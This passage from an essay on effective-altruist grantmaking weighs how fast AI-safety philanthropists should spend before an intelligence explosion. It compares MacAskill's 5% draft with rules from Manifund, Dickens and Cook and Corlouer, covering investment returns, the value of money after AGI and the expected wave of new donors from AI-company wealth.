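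MacAskill makes the case to his colleague Tom Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* The work is early-stage, according to the episode's published summary, which gives no percentage, so the 5% may well change.

The next table compares these figures with two simple rules applied to the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast, which gives general AI about a 44% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. The last two rows and all the yearly rates are new calculations that leave out investment growth.

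| Plan | Share of today's money spent by the end of 2029 | Yearly share of remaining money |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | 5% | 1.5% |
| Manifund | 30–50% | 10–18% |
| Square-root optimum | 55% | 20% |
| Dickens's rule for a single donor | 66% | 27% |

Even Manifund would spend more slowly than either rule implies. A later forecast doesn't bring the rules down to MacAskill's 5% either. On the 2026 expert panel's dates, with an overall median around 2057, Dickens's rule still implies spending up to 19% by the end of 2029. MacAskill's low figure has to come from something other than timelines. The two obvious candidates are investment returns, which both rules leave out, and the value of money after AGI, which both treat as zero.

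### Returns, and what unspent money is worth

MacAskill thinks a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow by a factor of 10 to 100. Cook and Corlouer assumed 20% growth a year at first, falling to 8.5%. At 20%, tenfold growth takes almost 13 years. Tenfold growth in five years requires a return of 58% a year, and hundredfold growth requires about 150%.

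The simplified version of Cook and Corlouer's model can show what this does to the spending rate. It needs one new number, v, the fraction of its value that unspent money keeps when AGI arrives:

spending rate = ((1 − v)h + d − 0.3r) / 0.7

As before, h is the hazard rate, d is the discount rate for other catastrophes, and r is the growth rate of capital. Cook and Corlouer's main runs set v, the share of its value that unspent money keeps after AGI, to zero. If v is one half, AGI destroys half the value of unspent money, so the risk of AGI counts half as much.

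The next table keeps the hazard rate at 15% a year, roughly what the mid-2026 Metaculus quartiles imply for the next few years, and d at 2%. Everyone in it has the same timelines. (These are new calculations. For the last two rows, r is the continuously compounded rate, 46% and 92%.)

| Growth of capital | Money worthless after AGI | Keeps a quarter of its value | Keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% a year | 21% | 15% | 10% |
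| 20% a year | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Tenfold in five years | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hundredfold in five years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A result of zero means that the funder should save for as long as such returns last. Changing two inputs, which Cook and Corlouer set by extrapolation and by assumption, can move the result from 21% to zero even if every date stays the same.

The table is exaggerated in one respect, because faster growth *raised* the best spending rate in the full model, which has an S-curve. But Cook and Corlouer didn't test growth anywhere near tenfold in five years, and it would be surprising if the effect held at that rate.

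### Whether money still buys safety

MacAskill says that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, and that AGI isn't a hard deadline for spending. Organisations are hard to scale today because good people are hard to hire. AI that can fully substitute for human workers would remove that limit, and a donor could then buy an enormous amount of research on, for example, biodefence or how AI systems work internally. Other prices would also shift as the price of cognitive work fell, leaving bargains for anyone who adapted faster than large institutions. These effects make v in the formula large, perhaps greater than one.

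Cook and Corlouer, by contrast, expected money spent during their fire alarm to achieve little. They imagined a few months in which one developer has a finished AGI, whereas MacAskill imagines a longer period in which AI labour is for sale. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to what will happen, and the value of v depends on it.

Manifund objects that a donor who waits until AI is better and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment is more or less letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have some control. Mowshowitz goes further, in a passage quoted in a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's reply. He argues that by the time the money has grown, either everyone is dead or the outcome is already lost, or things are going well and funding is abundant. In each case the money comes after the time when it mattered most, so v is close to zero.

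Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI may speed up the technology that the money is supposed to make safe. No published spending model includes this effect. It's probably small for a donor who buys existing shares on the stock market, since the money goes to the seller, and larger for one who puts new capital into an AI company.

Carol N (2026), who posted the reply on the forum, thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz differ mainly in their goals. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, and that aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. How to steer towards a very good future might be much clearer once the explosion is under way. Cook and Corlouer's objective counts only the chance that AGI goes well. MacAskill's spending rate depends on his goal, so a funder who aims to prevent a catastrophe when AGI arrives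 can't simply adopt it.

MacAskill's own earlier work argues partly against waiting. According to the abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always leave the challenges of that period to future AI systems and should begin preparing now. The two positions are compatible if preparation costs little. MacAskill wants donors to take the opportunities available today, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For a donor with $20 billion, spending 5% by the end of 2029 is about $300 million a year, so the 5% may partly be a judgement about how much good work there is to fund.

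He also favours spending now on anything that will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund answers that ordinary grants already do this. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice and a chance to see which grants worked. Other work has long lead times for physical reasons. One forum commenter mentions growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which should both happen well before AGI if the risk of war and pandemics rises near its arrival.

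This is probably the weakest part of the case for waiting, and MacAskill shares the worry that the whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can shorten. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a follow-up episode from October, discusses how donors could buy AI labour during the explosion and spend money after superintelligence. It also suggests that wealthy donors delegate much of their giving, which might help with the problem of spending so much so quickly.

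### Setting returns and timelines together

The spending table treats the growth rate and the hazard rate as separate inputs, but they are probably related, because whatever makes AGI arrive early should also make AI companies very valuable.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within five years, and that AI shares grow tenfold if it does and lose 80% of their value if it doesn't. The average outcome is growth of 5.1 times, or about 38% a year, and a modeller who enters that as the return will tell the funder to wait. But if money is useless after AGI, the funder can't use the tenfold gain. Each dollar saved is then worth 20 cents if AGI doesn't arrive and nothing if it does, an average of 10 cents, so the funder should spend now.

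If money keeps some value after AGI, the same shares look much better, because they pay out when there is most to buy. In this example, saving is better than spending now as long as a dollar during the intelligence explosion does at least 18% as much good as a dollar today. So a high return on AI shares supports waiting only if one also accepts MacAskill's other claim, that AGI isn't a deadline.

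Interest rates should move with timelines too, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard model,

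real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, it rises to 31%. If they instead expect a 10% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 13%. Long-term rates were nowhere near that high, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

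There are two consistent ways to interpret this in a spending model. Investors may be right that AGI is a long way off, in which case the model should use ordinary returns. Or they may be wrong, and a funder who knows better can buy AI shares cheaply before other investors realize their mistake. MacAskill takes the second view. A model that combines short timelines with a 5% return needs a reason why the funder can't profit from its knowledge, such as a policy against owning AI companies or a belief that prices will stay wrong until it's too late.

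The adjustment can be large even without exotic investments. If each extra percentage point of hazard rate raised the return on capital by one point, the 21% in the first cell of the spending table would fall to 14%. But a fund invested mainly in old long-term bonds would do badly in the meantime, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

A commenter on Dickens's 2026 post about his donor rule suggested assuming an investment return of 50% to 100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. Dickens usually assumes 5%, which would barely change the rule's results. As a rough check, the commenter reasoned that if AI, robotics and chips make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, their owners stand to gain about thirtyfold over a decade, or 40% a year.

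According to one reply, the hedge funds' record is no guide to future returns. Shares that have done especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful funds tend to drift back to average. An investor needs a reason to think the market is still wrong. The 3% argument is meant to provide one, but AI's share of capital can grow because companies build new data centres with new investors' money, which wouldn't necessarily make existing shares worth thirty times as much.

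A reader of Manifund's post had similar doubts and thought that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a trading firm. Manifund replied that large gains were plausible because the obvious AI investments had done far better than the market over the past couple of years. It disagreed with MacAskill about what happens to everyone else's money.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the largest safety funders are already heavily exposed to AI, so a crash would hit most of the field's money at once. Another commenter suggests that this may be tolerable, since a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and less urgent uses for the money.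 Here, the correlation between AI share prices and the urgency of spending favours holding AI shares. But Chen points out that a government could also shut down one company in favour of another, which would wipe out the money invested in it without reducing the danger from AI.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the market fell so far in late November that President Trump reinstated Nvidia's chief executive. To include such risks, a modeller can repeatedly draw an AGI date and a share-price path together, then look for the spending schedule that does best across all the draws. Cook's Monte Carlo runs used random returns, and the natural next step is to link those returns to the date AGI arrives.

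### New donors

Manifund's main argument is that many other future donors hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies, and that their wealth will grow as fast as the savings of a donor who waits. These shareholders have promised to give but haven't yet been able to sell.

In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are ready to give will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total funding. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding, waiting makes the money 50 times less useful. The investment return doesn't change the donor's share because it multiplies everyone's money equally.

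The factor of 50 depends on assuming that returns diminish very steeply. Under the square-root rule from the first section, giving now does only 2.6 times as much good as waiting, and with hundredfold growth, waiting does about 20% more good. The example also compares giving to one narrow field today with giving to every cause later, even though Americans alone already give around $600 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the new money went to the donor's own field, the donor's share would fall from 50% to 9%, which is still a good reason to give early, but a much weaker one.

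In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion, Alexander Berger puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks spending of 10% a year is plausible but very uncertain, because it depends on the share prices of two companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is more doubtful. He says that even the wealthy gave only 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier booms, and that new donors may leave their money in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout.

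| Estimate | Money available | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer, 2022, AI risk only | $4 billion | About $0.1 billion |
| Berger, at 10% a year | $400 billion | $40 billion |
| The same, at a private foundation's 5% minimum | $400 billion | $20 billion |
| The same, at Reich's 1–1.5% | $400 billion | $4–6 billion |
| Upper end in the Asterisk discussion | – | $50–100 billion |
| Manifund | – | $100 billion |

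The third and fourth rows are new calculations. Only the first row is limited to AI risk, but Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety in particular. If 1% of $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, three to four times what Cook and Corlouer counted from the two largest funders in 2022.

Each dollar donated to other causes may also soon do less good, according to Shqipmedia's *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026), an Albanian version of an article from The Economist. The article predicts that the cost of saving a child's life will rise from about $5,000.

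Cook and Corlouer's model cannot represent any of this. It includes new donors in the growth rate of its single fund, so it treats new donations the same way as a high investment return. But a high return gives a donor who has cash now a reason to wait, while the prospect of new donors is a reason to spend sooner, because they will pay for the later years anyway.

Suppose donors with cash hold $20 billion, donors who can't yet sell their shares hold $400 billion, and the best plan is to spend 5% of the total, or $21 billion, in the next few years. The donors with cash should then spend everything they have, even though the community is saving 95% of its wealth. On these numbers, MacAskill's 5% could be right for the community but far too low for donors with cash. Berger reaches much the same conclusion without a model, arguing that donors with money available today should probably spend faster,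 to fill the gaps before the new money comes and to build organisations that can absorb it.

That period may already be ending. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. This brings some of its donors closer to being able to give.

Actual spending is still small next to these sums. Berger says Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation last year and that $40 billion is about five Gates Foundations, which implies Coefficient Giving gave around $800 million. That total includes global health, farm animals and housing, so its AI safety spending must be well below it. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion across all causes by the end of 2026. Berger attributes roughly half of the $400 billion to the foundation, so the pledge is about 0.5% of its assets.

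If the new donors are that slow, Manifund's large predicted influx of money will arrive late, and a donor who saves for a few years will lose less. Reich suggests they might move faster, because people who made their fortunes from AI often believe that AGI is close and will bring abundance, which leaves them little reason to build a foundation meant to last forever. MacAskill's argument gives the same people a reason to hold on to their money a while longer. The argument is much weaker for small donors, as he says, presumably because today's best projects can absorb everything they have to give.
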